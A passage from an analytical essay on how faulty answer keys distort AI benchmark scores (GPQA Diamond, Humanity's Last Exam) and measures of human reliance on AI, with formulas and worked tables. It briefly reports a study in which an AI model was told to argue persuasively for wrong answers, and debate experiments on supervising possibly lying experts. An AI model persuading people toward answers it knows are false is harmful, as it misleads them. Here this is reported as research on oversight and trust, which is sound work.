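Above 96%, however, two faulty questions are enough to account for the gap between the leading models. Diamond has 198 questions, so one percentage point is about two of them. The best model misses about seven questions and leads Gemini 3.8 Flash by two. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026), which tests decisions that models make from unfinished reasoning, found two Diamond questions on which all seven of its runs agreed on an option other than the keyed one. A hand check of three suspect questions, including one of those two,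 found independent support for the key being wrong in one case. Another question was ambiguous, and the third listed the same wrong option twice.

Chance adds to the uncertainty. A model with a true score of 96% would typically score 1.4 points higher or lower on a fresh sample of 198 equally hard questions. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page, which had three models within 0.75 points of one another on September 1, 2026, says the company no longer runs the test on new models because performance has saturated. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) had already called GPQA "clearly saturated" in May.

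Human participants score much further below the limit that wrong keys set. The PhD experts OpenAI recruited scored just under 70% on Diamond. If 3% of the keys are wrong and m = 1/3, measured differences in accuracy between people shrink by only 4%. The key can therefore be accurate enough for comparing groups of people even if it has too many errors for comparing the best AI models.

### Correcting Humanity's Last Exam

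According to the formulas, scores should rise when someone corrects a faulty key. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba, 2026) tested this in two stages on all 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam.

In the first stage, outside experts judged whether each question, its keyed answer and the writer's rationale were valid. AI models also attempted each question eight times to show reviewers where the models' answers differed from the key. The team's own experts then weighed this evidence and accepted a question unchanged only if they saw no problem with its wording or answer. They accepted 668 questions on this basis.

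The second stage covered flawed questions that experts could repair without changing what the question was meant to test. Two expert teams independently proposed corrections, AI models suggested others and checked for consistency, and the in-house experts chose the final version. This produced 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 stayed uncertain because settling them would have required rarer expertise, an authoritative outside reference or the end of a dispute among experts.

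These counts do not mean that only 668 questions had correct answers. Some of the 1,143 needed changes only to the rationale, which plays no part in scoring. Zhai and colleagues therefore report separate results for the questions whose wording or keyed answer changed. Across eight models, they put the average gain at 7 to 10 percentage points on the exam as a whole and 30 to 40 points on these repaired questions. The detailed results cover seven of the models, with five attempts at each text-only question:

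| Model | Whole exam, original | Whole exam, revised | Repaired questions, original | Repaired questions, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
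| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

For most of the models, the gain on the whole exam is about 26% of the gain on the repaired questions, which implies that roughly a quarter of the text-only questions had their wording or answer changed.

The original faults also made the models look more overconfident than they were. GPT-5.2's calibration error, which measures the gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy, fell from 63 to 28 on the repaired questions.

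Wrong keys had surely taken away some of the 30 to 40 points, but not necessarily all of them. One computer science question asked how often a large language model accepts text drafted by an identical copy of itself, under a standard method for speeding up such models. The question's writer answered "less than 1", because different computations on a chip can give slightly different numbers. In theory the rate is exactly 1. Correcting that key gives credit to models that had already answered correctly, without changing the question.

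Other repairs change the question. One chemistry item gave molecular masses that could not satisfy its equation, so no answer was right. With the masses corrected, the answer is cardiolipin, which matches the missing lipid. A model that solves the new version may have made no identifiable mistake on the old one, but the new question is different and possibly easier. AI models also helped propose and check the repairs, which could have biased some of the new answers toward those that models tend to give.

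The weaker models' results are a reason to take this seriously. Based on calculations from the table, Grok 4.1 scored about 24% on the questions whose wording and answer stayed the same, but 43% on the repaired ones. Gemini 3 Pro scored almost the same on both, at 48% and 49%. If the revision had only removed random errors from the key, each model should have done about as well on the repaired questions as on the rest.

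One explanation is that the repaired questions are easier. Another is that the exam's admission rule kept out easy questions only if their keys were correct. A study of image recognition shows the same effect. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) examined 1,892 photographs on which all 66 classifiers in one group were marked wrong. Human relabelling showed that 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% in the full collection. For 71% of the 1,892, at least one classifier had named something that was really in the picture.

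In a set filtered this way, answerers can be more accurate on questions with wrong keys than on the others. The independence assumption then fails in the opposite direction from before, and the inverse formula underestimates true accuracy.

Zhai and colleagues' results can't separate these explanations. A study could measure the damage from wrong keys more cleanly by scoring the models' original responses against both the original and the corrected key, using only questions whose answer changed but whose wording did not.

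Removing flawed questions instead of repairing them creates a different problem, because the removal can itself raise a model's score. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists audit the exam's physics questions. To save effort, the physicists checked only those that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt in a separate set of runs. The model's score rose from 47.3% on 202 questions to 78.7% on the 116 that remained. If it had scored zero on the 86 removed questions, their removal alone would have lifted its score to 82%. The physicists may well have been right about each question they rejected, but they did not look for wrong keys that the model had matched. The higher score is therefore better evidence that they found many faults than of the model's exact ability.

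### When wrong keys change a ranking

Researchers often argue that errors in a key do not matter for comparisons, because everyone is scored against the same key. *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of how honestly AI models explain their answers, makes this argument about its 12 models. The first formula supports it if e and m are the same for all the models and the models' errors are independent of the key's. Wrong keys then shrink every gap between models by the same factor and do not change their expected order.

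Wrong keys can change how models rank if some models match more of them than others. In an invented example, 10% of the keys are wrong. Model X gets 90% of the questions with correct keys right and matches 10% of the wrong keys, so it scores 82%. Model Y gets only 87% of the questions with correct keys right, but it scores 83.3% because it matches half of the wrong keys.

If a share e of the questions on a test have wrong keys, those questions can contribute at most e to the gap between two scores. When 10% of keys are wrong, a lead of 12 points must come partly from questions with correct keys, but a lead of 3 points could come entirely from questions with wrong keys.

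Actual corrections mostly fit this pattern. *From Small to Large* (2026) had an AI model audit the keys of 612 medical questions. Dropping the 125 it flagged raised the scores of all twelve models by two to three points and changed their order only by separating two tied models by 0.3 points. Epoch AI's rescoring of FrontierMath also left the rankings broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Guo rescored models on part of ImageNet-Hard, a set of difficult photographs. In that part, 32% of the images had no correct label among the accepted answers, yet the correction moved the top ten models by at most two places.

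On the whole of Humanity's Last Exam, the seven models in the table also kept their order, except that Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max were no longer tied. The gaps mostly narrowed, although the simple formula predicts they should widen. Gemini 3 Pro's lead over DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 15.5 points to 11.8. The models had very similar scores on the repaired questions, whereas the stronger ones had matched more of the keys on the original versions. Some of those keys may have been right, with only the questions' wording at fault. On the repaired questions alone, GPT-5.2 rose from third to first.

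Larger reversals happen when scores are close together. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 went from third lowest to second place after a benchmark was revised. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* points out that once leading systems are within a point of one another, a few percent of wrong labels can decide their order.

The way auditors choose questions can also produce a reversal. On UGPhysics, a set of undergraduate problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro led GPT-5.6 Sol by 86.5% to 83.0%. After Ansari and colleagues removed the flawed questions, Gemini trailed by 90.9% to 92.1%. The auditors had again checked only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. A question would have stayed in the test if its wrong key matched GPT-5.6 Sol's answer and Gemini lost a mark because of it, so the new order may be no fairer than the old one. To support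 a ranking, auditors should either choose questions without regard to any one model's failures or check the failures of every model in the comparison.

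## How do wrong keys distort measures of reliance on AI?

If 10% of the keys are wrong, nobody's accuracy score can be off by more than 10 percentage points. Measures of reliance can be off by much more, because they treat the questions that the AI got wrong as a separate group. A good AI gets few questions wrong, so a small number of wrong keys can outnumber its real mistakes.

### The standard measures

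In most reliance experiments, the participant answers a question alone, sees the AI's answer, and then gives a final answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found a routine like this in 20.

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) defines two measures. *Relative AI reliance* is how often participants switch to the advice when their first answer is wrong and the advice is right. *Relative self-reliance* is how often they keep a right first answer when the advice is wrong. Both are proportions from 0 to 1, and a participant who always knew whether to trust the advice would score 1 on each. Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases in which the first answer already matches the advice, because those cases don't show whether the participant relied on the AI or on themselves.

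Simpler measures ignore the first answer. The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong AI answers that participants accept, and the under-reliance rate is the share of right ones that they reject. A hidden-answer study that shows the AI's answer from the start has to use these rates. By Raees and Papangelis' count, 13 of the 22 experiments report over-reliance, 10 relative AI reliance, 9 relative self-reliance and 8 under-reliance. To calculate any of the four, researchers use the answer key to decide when the AI was right.

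In a task with two options, either the participant or the AI is right whenever they differ. A wrong key swaps them:

| First answer | AI advice | Participant | Scored with a correct key | Scored with a wrong key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Switches | Correct AI reliance | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Holds firm | Under-reliance | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Holds firm | Correct self-reliance | Under-reliance |
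| Right | Wrong | Switches | Over-reliance | Correct AI reliance |

A wrong key makes each correct switch count as over-reliance and each correct refusal count as under-reliance. It also makes bad decisions count as good ones, but these errors don't fully offset the others if participants decide well more often than badly.

### How many of the AI's apparent errors are real?

Let p be the AI's true accuracy and e the key error rate, and suppose that the AI's errors are independent of the key's. With two options, the AI's answer can differ from the key in two ways. Either the AI is right and the key is wrong, which happens at the rate pe, or the AI is wrong and the key is right, at the rate (1 − p)(1 − e). The share of apparent AI errors that are really key errors is therefore

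pe / (pe + (1 − p)(1 − e))

| AI's true accuracy | 2% of keys wrong | 5% of keys wrong | 10% of keys wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3% | 7% | 14% |
| 80% | 8% | 17% | 31% |
| 95% | 28% | 50% | 68% |
| 99% | 67% | 84% | 92% |

When the AI's error rate equals the key's, half of the advice that the study counts as wrong is actually right. If the AI is more accurate than the key, most of it is right. A key with 5% errors is good enough for studying how people respond to the mistakes of an AI that is right 60% of the time, but close to useless for one that is right 99% of the time. Adding more answer options barely reduces the problem. With four options and random errors, the 68% in the table becomes 66%.

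If the AI shares some of the key's errors, fewer of its answers are scored as wrong, but a larger share of those can be correct. Suppose that a hypothetical set of 100 two-option questions has 10 wrong keys and that the AI gets 5 questions wrong. If 3 of those 5 errors fall on questions with wrong keys, they match the key and are scored as correct. The other 2 errors are scored as wrong, and so are the AI's 7 correct answers to the remaining questions with wrong keys. Those 7 answers make up 78% of the 9 apparent AI errors, compared with an expected 68% if the AI's errors were independent of the key's.

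In the physics audit by Ansari and colleagues, physicists reviewed all 250 questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt in four of the test sets. They blamed the model for 12 and found a fault in the question or the reference answer in 143. In the other 95, the model's answer and the key were both right, but the marker had failed to see that they matched. For example, the model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6) and the key gave it as √6P/18, which is the same quantity. A participant who trusted the model on that question would count as over-relying even though the key was correct.

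These figures overstate the problem for a typical study. Some of the 143 questions were ambiguous or incomplete, so the model was not necessarily right about them. Selecting only questions that the model always failed also raises the share of faulty ones, as selecting hard questions does in general.

### Choosing questions by the AI's score

The way researchers choose questions can make the distortion worse. They need many examples of bad advice to study how people handle it, and a good AI gives few, so they often add questions that the AI got wrong. Schemmer and colleagues used a program that detected fake hotel reviews with 86% accuracy, but they selected reviews so that half of its advice was wrong. This did no harm in their experiment because crowd workers had written the fake reviews for research, and the labels recorded which reviews were fake. If an AI with the same true accuracy were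 scored against an expert-written key that was wrong 10% of the time, about 41% of the advice selected as wrong would be right.

The effect is larger for a better AI. In an invented example, an AI is right on 95% of two-option questions and 10% of the keys are wrong. The researchers choose 20 questions where the AI's answer matches the key and 20 where it doesn't. About 14 of the second 20 have wrong keys, so 34% of the keys in the experiment are wrong, more than three times the rate in the pool. Participants see an AI that is right about 84% of the time, but the researchers score it as right half the time.

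Producing the wrong advice deliberately is safer. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) prepared both correct and incorrect advice for each of two questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and chose at random which version a participant saw. If right and wrong advice are equally common, p is 50% and the formula gives a share of exactly e, so if 10% of the key's answers were wrong, only 10% of the apparent AI errors would come from the key. But this adviser is far worse than the ones participants use in daily life, and they may learn to distrust it.

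### A worked example

In a hypothetical two-option task, a participant's first answer differs from the AI's in 200 cases. The AI is right in 180 of them, and the participant switches to the AI's answer in 162 of those, so relative AI reliance is 0.90. The participant is right in the other 20 and keeps their first answer in 14 of those, so relative self-reliance is 0.70.

If 10% of the keys in each group are wrong, 18 of the 180 cases and 2 of the 20 switch groups.

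| | Cases | Switches | Holds firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, key right | 162 | 145.8 | 16.2 |
| AI wrong, key wrong | 2 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| **Scored as right advice** | **164** | **146.4** | **17.6** |
| AI wrong, key right | 18 | 5.4 | 12.6 |
| AI right, key wrong | 18 | 16.2 | 1.8 |
| **Scored as wrong advice** | **36** | **21.6** | **14.4** |

Measured AI reliance is 146.4/164, or 0.89, almost unchanged. Measured self-reliance is 14.4/36, or 0.40, so a participant who resists bad advice 70% of the time appears to resist it only 40% of the time.

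The two measures react so differently because the groups differ in size. The 2 cases that join the large group make up about 1% of it, while the 18 that join the small group make up half. In those 18, the participant did what a sensible person should do with good advice and mostly took it. If k is the share of supposedly wrong advice that was in fact right, then

measured self-reliance = (1 − k) × true self-reliance + k × (1 − true AI reliance)

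Here k is one half, and the result is 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.40. The formula in the previous part gives the same k if p stands for how often the AI is right when it and the participant differ, which is 90% here. Because of the last term in the sum, if the participant got better at using the AI and accepted all of its good advice, their measured self-reliance would fall from 0.40 to 0.35, even though they resisted bad advice as often as before. This can mislead a study that compares groups.

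Wrong keys barely distort these measures when participants can't tell good advice from bad. In the Schemmer experiment, people who saw the program's advice without an explanation switched their answers in about 30% of cases when the advice was right and 28% when it was wrong. A wrong key puts some cases in the wrong group, but the measured rates hardly change because people behave almost the same way in both groups. The distortion is largest for the participants who are best at judging advice.

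Measured self-reliance falls less when questions have more than two options. When the AI is right and the key is wrong, the participant's first answer counts as right only if it matches the key. Otherwise both the participant and the AI count as wrong, and the case drops out of both measures. Suppose the 200 cases came from four-option questions and the participant's wrong first answers matched a wrong key a third of the time. Only 6 of the 18 cases would join the small group, and measured self-reliance would be 0.55. If the participant shared the key writer's misconceptions, all 18 would join it, and the figure would be 0.40 again.

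### Confidence

Many studies also ask participants how sure they are. People are well calibrated if their confidence matches their accuracy, so that the answers they give with 70% confidence, for example, are right 70% of the time. Wrong keys make well-calibrated people look overconfident. By the accuracy formula from the previous section, if 10% of the keys to two-option questions are wrong, a person who is 95% confident and right 95% of the time scores 86%, which is nine percentage points below their confidence. At 70% confidence the gap is four points, and at 50% it disappears. For a well-calibrated person with confidence c the gap is e(2c − 1), so it is largest for the most confident participants, even though their confidence is justified.

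The error can also hide a real fault. Someone who claims 86% confidence on those same answers is underconfident, but the faulty key would make them look perfectly calibrated. Wrong keys distort measures of AI models' calibration in the same way, as happened with GPT-5.2 on Humanity's Last Exam.

Wrong keys can also make findings about confidence hard to interpret. Bo and colleagues report that in some conditions participants' confidence rose more after a wrong decision about whether to rely on the AI than after a right one. Wrong keys are an unlikely explanation here, because the correct answers came from LSAT answer keys and, for a second task, from hand counts of beans in jars. They would be a likely explanation if the same result came from a study with an expert-written key and a strong AI. A participant who gives up a wrong answer for the AI's right one should feel surer, but if the key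 is wrong, the switch is scored as a bad decision.

### Does decision theory avoid the problem?

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to the usual measures for a different reason. They don't want to judge reliance by how each case turned out, because following an adviser who is very likely to be right is sensible even when the adviser turns out to be wrong. They define a person's reliance level as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from their own, and compare it with the level a rational decision-maker would choose with the same information. People over-rely if their level is higher and under-rely if it is lower.

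The framework also divides a person's lost marks into two parts. *Reliance loss* comes from taking the AI's advice too often or too rarely overall, and *discrimination loss* comes from taking it in the wrong cases. To separate them, Guo and colleagues calculate the best possible score for someone who takes the advice exactly as often as the participant did.

The reliance level can be measured without a key. In the invented example, the participant takes the AI's answer in 168 of the 200 cases, or 84%, regardless of the key. But the appropriate level and both losses depend on who was right, which researchers have to judge by the key. The next table shows the appropriate level and both losses for a rational decision-maker who can tell in every case which answer will be scored as correct.

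| | Correct key | 10% of keys wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Participant's reliance level | 84% | 84% |
| Appropriate reliance level | 90% | 82% |
| Verdict | Under-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Marks lost by taking advice too often or too rarely | 12 | 4 |
| Marks lost by taking it in the wrong cases | 12 | 35.2 |

With a correct key, someone who took the AI's answer 168 times and chose those cases perfectly would score 188 out of 200, while the participant scores 176. With the faulty key, the perfect chooser would score 196 and the participant 160.8. The faulty key makes the participant seem to rely on the AI too much rather than too little, and nearly all the loss seems to come from trusting it on the wrong questions. A designer who believed these figures would try to help people spot the AI's mistakes, even though half of the true loss came from taking its advice too rarely.

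The example uses the framework's most demanding benchmark, which treats every outcome in the data as predictable. Its rational decision-maker therefore foresees the key's errors and benefits from them. Guo and colleagues call this benchmark an upper bound and warn that it overfits, meaning that it treats chance features of the data as real patterns. They used it for their main reanalysis of three earlier experiments and confirmed their conclusions with a lower bound, which groups similar cases and learns the better choice for each group, with checks on data it has not yet used.

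Wrong keys should distort the lower bound much less, because nobody can learn to predict errors that are scattered at random. If nothing about the 200 cases showed when the AI was wrong, the best policy under either key would be to follow it every time, and the participant would correctly be classed as under-relying. Wrong keys that cluster in one topic, as they may in MMLU's virology questions, could still distort the lower bound, because a policy learned from them would reject good advice on that topic. The framework therefore solves part of the problem if researchers use the lower bound as their benchmark.

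In an earlier experiment with LSAT questions, Guo and colleagues found a loss profile like the one in the right-hand column: participants lost little by relying on the AI too much and a great deal by relying on it in the wrong cases. Errors in the key probably don't explain that result, because the LSAT is a professionally produced exam. In a study with a key that one expert wrote and nobody checked, the same profile could come from participants' poor judgment or from errors in the key.

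### Reliance studies with a second key

Few reliance studies seem to report a key error rate, and fewer correct for one. Some avoid the need to do either by using tasks whose answers the researchers control. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) asked people to tell colds, influenza and dengue apart in invented patients whose diseases the researchers had set. Bo and colleagues knew that their jars held 403 chickpeas and 856 jellybeans. They also avoided questions that depend on specialist knowledge, so that ordinary people could reason their way to an answer, but hidden-answer studies are usually about such questions.

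In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) scored the same decisions against two expert keys. They had 51 Hungarian high-school students judge 50 knee X-rays for osteoarthritis, with and without advice from an image classifier. The first key was the set of labels from a public collection of X-rays. For the second, a radiologist and two trainees graded the images without seeing those labels. The graders found 23 of the 50 images too uncertain to call. Their grades for the other 27 differed from the public labels on five images, all labeled healthy in the first key and diseased in the second.

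The over-reliance rate, here the share of all AI-assisted judgments in which a student followed wrong advice, fell from 15.6% under the first key to 7.8% under the second. Slightly more than half of the drop, to 11.4%, came from leaving out the 23 uncertain images, and the rest came from the five reversed labels. The classifier had marked three of those five images "diseased", so 101 judgments that agreed with it changed from over-reliance to appropriate reliance. It had marked the other two "healthy", and 51 judgments changed in the opposite direction.

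The two keys disagree on more judgments than the net change of 50 suggests. Under the first key, there are about 157 cases of over-reliance on the 27 images. If the panel is right, students were accepting correct advice in nearly two-thirds of these. Under the second key, there are about 107 cases, almost half of which were good decisions under the first key.

The data also allow a rough test of the formula for apparent AI errors. According to the panel, the classifier was right on 21 of the 27 images (78%) and the original labels were wrong on 5 (19%). From these rates, the formula predicts that 44% of the classifier's apparent errors under the original labels were really label errors. The actual share was three of seven (43%). With so few images, a match this close is partly luck.

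All of this assumes that the panel's grades are correct, which Baltay and colleagues are careful not to do. The three readers often gave different grades before they discussed the images, and on average they saw more disease than the people who made the original labels. The five reversals may reflect a stricter or looser standard rather than mistakes. The treatment of the uncertain images matters even more. Over-reliance accounts for 354 of the 2,550 AI-assisted judgments (13.9%) if those images all count as healthy, and 533 (20.9%) if they all count as diseased. The same decisions by the same students can therefore produce an over-reliance rate anywhere from 7.8% to 20.9%, and no one can tell which rate is right without first settling what the X-rays show.

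### Correcting the measures

Baltay and colleagues recommend that researchers include errors in the key in their analysis of reliance. For a two-option task, this is simple if e is known and wrong keys are equally common whoever was right and whatever the participant did. Count the switches in cases scored as right advice and in cases scored as wrong advice. The true number of switches to wrong advice is then

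((1 − e) × switches scored as wrong advice − e × switches scored as right advice) / (1 − 2e)

The same formula works for refusals. In the 200-case example, it gives (0.9 × 21.6 − 0.1 × 146.4)/0.8 = 6 switches to wrong advice and (0.9 × 14.4 − 0.1 × 17.6)/0.8 = 14 refusals of wrong advice. Self-reliance is then 14/20 = 0.70, which is its true value.

The trouble is that the answer depends heavily on e. The next table applies the correction to the same measured counts with different guesses.

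| Assumed key error rate | Corrected AI reliance | Corrected self-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.89 | 0.40 |
| 5% | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| 8% | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 12% | 0.90 | 0.88 |

At 13% the formula gives a negative number of switches to wrong advice, which is impossible. Measured AI reliance hardly changes, so a study can report it with some confidence even if its key is mediocre. To correct self-reliance, researchers would need to know the key error rate to within a percentage point or two, and few audits of expert-written keys are nearly that precise. Even then, sampling error would be large, because the corrected figure in this example is based on about 20 cases. Finding the wrong keys and rescoring those cases would be far more useful than a better estimate of how many keys are wrong.

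## When does following a correct adviser count as a mistake?

The individual decisions behind distorted reliance figures can be sensible. Suppose a hidden-answer study had used the ampoule question from Humanity's Last Exam, and that FutureHouse is right to reject the keyed answer of one hour. A participant first guesses one hour. The AI answers that staff must use an opened ampoule immediately, because the one-hour limit applies only to vials. The participant finds this convincing and switches.

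This is how people should use an adviser who knows more than they do. But the participant loses a mark, and the switch counts as over-reliance, while someone who ignored the explanation and stayed with one hour would get the mark.

Some studies also tell participants the keyed answer after each question, so the participant who switched would read that the correct answer was one hour. They couldn't tell whether the AI or the key was wrong, and would probably blame the AI. They would also leave the study with a false belief about drug safety.

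### What false feedback would teach

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how much trust depends on feedback. Undergraduates answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics and probability, and then discussed five of them with an AI model that argued for an assigned answer. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how many participants it persuaded in the fifth conversation.

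| Experiment | Feedback after each conversation | Model had always been right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Second | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Third | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| Third | No | 38% | – | 48% |

The model had a harder task in the third experiment, where it argued for the wrong answer to a final question that the participant had already answered correctly with about 95% confidence. The table leaves out participants in that experiment who got a one-line hint instead of a conversation. The model's record made no reliable difference in either of the two experiments without feedback, and the 10-point gap in the last row is small enough to be chance.

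These experiments used accurate feedback, so they didn't test the effect of false feedback. That effect can be inferred fairly directly, because people who can't judge the advice for themselves can't tell when the feedback is wrong. If a faulty key marks a good adviser's correct answers as mistakes, these people should lose trust in the adviser, much as they do when a sound key exposes a bad one.

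People who know something about the subject might be harder to persuade. In each participant's first conversation, about a question they had answered confidently, the model persuaded 84% of those it disagreed with when it argued for the right answer and 57% when it argued for the wrong one. Jones and colleagues found no such advantage for right answers on the questions participants were least sure of, which are the kind that hidden-answer studies mostly use.

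Someone who learns only from feedback learns how often the adviser matches the key. By the accuracy formula, an adviser who is right on 95% of two-option questions appears to be right on 86% if 10% of the keys are wrong. This difference can change what a sensible person does. Suppose a participant is justifiably 90% sure of an answer and the AI disagrees. If the participant's and the AI's errors are independent, the AI is right and the participant wrong in 0.95 × 0.10 = 9.5% of all cases, and the reverse is true in 0.05 × 0.90 = 4.5%. The AI is therefore right in about 68% of their disagreements, and the participant should switch. A participant who has learned the 86% figure would compare 8.6% with 12.6%, put the AI's chance of being right at 41%, and keep an answer that is probably wrong.

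In a short session, wrong keys would affect some participants more than others. With 10% of keys wrong, about a third of participants would see at least one wrong key in four questions, while the rest would get accurate feedback throughout. In the first experiment, participants who had seen the model fail twice in four conversations moved their confidence 30 points toward its answer in the fifth, compared with 48 points for those who had never seen it fail. Two wrong keys that marked the model's correct answers as wrong could plausibly have a similar effect.

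Errors in the answer key might also make an honest adviser look dishonest. Participants who had talked to the model that was always wrong rated two explanations for its answers on a seven-point scale. They gave 5.7 to "it made errors" and 5.9 to "someone told it to mislead me". The second was true, but they couldn't tell the two apart.

### How shared errors reverse a comparison

In the cases so far, errors in the key have only made the AI look worse than it is. They can also make the better adviser score lower than a worse one that shares the key's mistakes. In a hypothetical example, an AI and a group of specialists answer 100 two-option questions, and the key is wrong on 10 of them.

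| | Questions | AI | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key right | 85 | Right, gets the mark | Right, get the mark |
| Key right | 5 | Wrong, no mark | Wrong, no mark |
| Key wrong | 10 | Right, no mark | Wrong, get the mark |
| **Truly right** | | **95** | **85** |
| **Score** | | **85** | **95** |

The AI and the specialists disagree on only ten questions, and the AI is right on all ten. But the answer key contains the specialists' answers to those questions, so the study would find that the specialists are better and that participants who side with the AI against them are always making a mistake. Even careful specialists could give these wrong answers if they had learned the same outdated rule as the colleague who wrote the key.

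Feedback would make things worse, because participants would see the AI marked wrong every time the two advisers disagreed. In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, a good record helped AI advisers more than human ones, so a record made worse by a faulty key may also hurt AI advisers more.

A little algebra shows when a comparison reverses. On a two-option question with a wrong key, an answerer either is right or gets the mark, never both. If r is the share of wrong keys that an answerer matches, then

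score − true accuracy = e(2r − 1)

and for two answerers

measured gap = true gap + 2e(r₁ − r₂)

In the example, the AI has a true lead of 10 points and matches none of the wrong keys, while the specialists match all of them, so the measured gap is 10 − 20 = −10 points. With 10% of keys wrong, shared errors could in principle hide or reverse a true lead of up to 20 points.

On two-option questions, errors in the key that are independent of how well people answer don't change who is expected to score higher, as long as fewer than half the keys are wrong. They only shrink the expected gap between two scores, multiplying it by 1 − 2e, where e is the share of keys that are wrong. The better answerer has the same advantage whether the key is right or wrong, so with 10% of keys wrong, that advantage counts in their favour on 90% of the questions and against them on 10%. Chance can still reverse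 a small lead in a small sample.

The reversal can happen even if the specialists repeat only some of the key's mistakes. In the example, the AI and the specialists do equally well on questions with sound keys, so repeating even one mistake is enough. If the specialists repeated two of the ten mistakes, they would be right on 93 questions and score 87 against the key, ahead of the AI's 85. If the AI were right on four more of the soundly keyed questions than the specialists, the specialists would have to repeat at least five of the ten mistakes to outscore it.

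### Judges who could not read the story

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports a hidden-answer study and documents the faults in its answer key unusually well. The study examined whether people can get the truth from advisers who know more than they do and may be lying, as future AI systems might. In the main experiment the advisers were human, many of them from New York University's debate team. Each judge saw a question about a science fiction story and two possible answers, but could not read the story.

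In a debate, two people who had read the story argued for opposite answers. In a *consultancy*, one person argued for an answer that the researchers had assigned at random, so it matched the key about half the time. The advisers could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine. Judges could ask questions for as many rounds as they liked, but each round slightly lowered their score. They chose the keyed answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. When the AI model GPT-4 played the advisers, the rates were about equal, at 78% for debates and 80% for consultancies.

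Michael and colleagues took their questions from a reading test called QuALITY, using only those on which every validator with unlimited time (usually three or five people) had chosen the keyed answer. Like the filter for GPQA Diamond, this filter removes careless errors more reliably than shared ones, so after each session the researchers asked the debaters, who now knew the keyed answer, to rate how correct it was from 1 (wrong) to 5 (right).

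The debaters gave a 3, meaning the two answers were equally defensible, in 10% of cases. They gave a 2 in 1% of cases and a 1 in 2%. Counting each 3 as half right, Michael and colleagues put the accuracy ceiling at about 92.5%. (The rounded percentages give 92%.) By that measure, judges of debates fell 8.5 points short of the best possible score, not 16. But the ratings are opinions, and a debater who has just lost has a motive to find fault with the key.

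The ceiling also affects how to interpret the judges' confidence. When judges of human debates were at least 95% confident, they chose the keyed answer only 88% of the time, and Michael and colleagues describe them as overconfident in this range. But if 7.5% of keys are wrong, a well-calibrated judge who is 97% sure of the true answer would match the key only about 90% of the time. Much of the apparent overconfidence could therefore come from errors in the key. The judges could still have allowed for these errors, because they knew their task was to predict the keyed answer.

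The team also labelled the causes of error in sessions where judges chose the wrong option. They attributed 13% of the mistaken debates and 4% of the mistaken consultancies to a bad question, meaning one with a false premise or a plainly wrong keyed answer. These percentages are consistent with 3 of 24 debates and 1 of 25 consultancies.

The contrast between 13% and 4% is weaker than it looks. If mistakes in both formats were equally likely to involve a bad question, at least three of the four cases would still fall among the debates nearly 30% of the time by chance. Judges of debates also make fewer mistakes of other kinds, so bad questions should account for a larger share of mistakes in debates even if they did the same harm in both formats. Bad questions led to mistakes in about 2% of all debates and 1% of all consultancies. As advisers and judges improve, errors in the key will explain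 a larger share of the mistakes that remain.

These four cases do not explain why debate did better. Counting the judges as correct in all four would raise debate to 86% and consultancy to 75%, which would widen the gap slightly.

### Guessing what the writer meant

The debaters' ratings imply that a judge who always chose the answer with the best support in the story would have been marked wrong in about 12 of the 154 debates because the key was wrong or arguable. That is half the number of mistakes the actual judges made, and four times the number the team attributed to bad questions. The gap is partly due to the team's "bad question" label, which did not cover questions that were merely arguable. But the actual judges could also do better than this hypothetical judge by working out what the question's writer had in mind.

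Michael and colleagues told the judges to look for the answer that the writer had marked as correct, and ranked them on a leaderboard by the probability they gave to that answer. The paper acknowledges that debates then turn into "judgments about the data generating process", which includes the mistakes that writers tend to make. Before the adviser had written anything, one judge reasoned that an option seemed too clever for the writer to have invented as a wrong answer.

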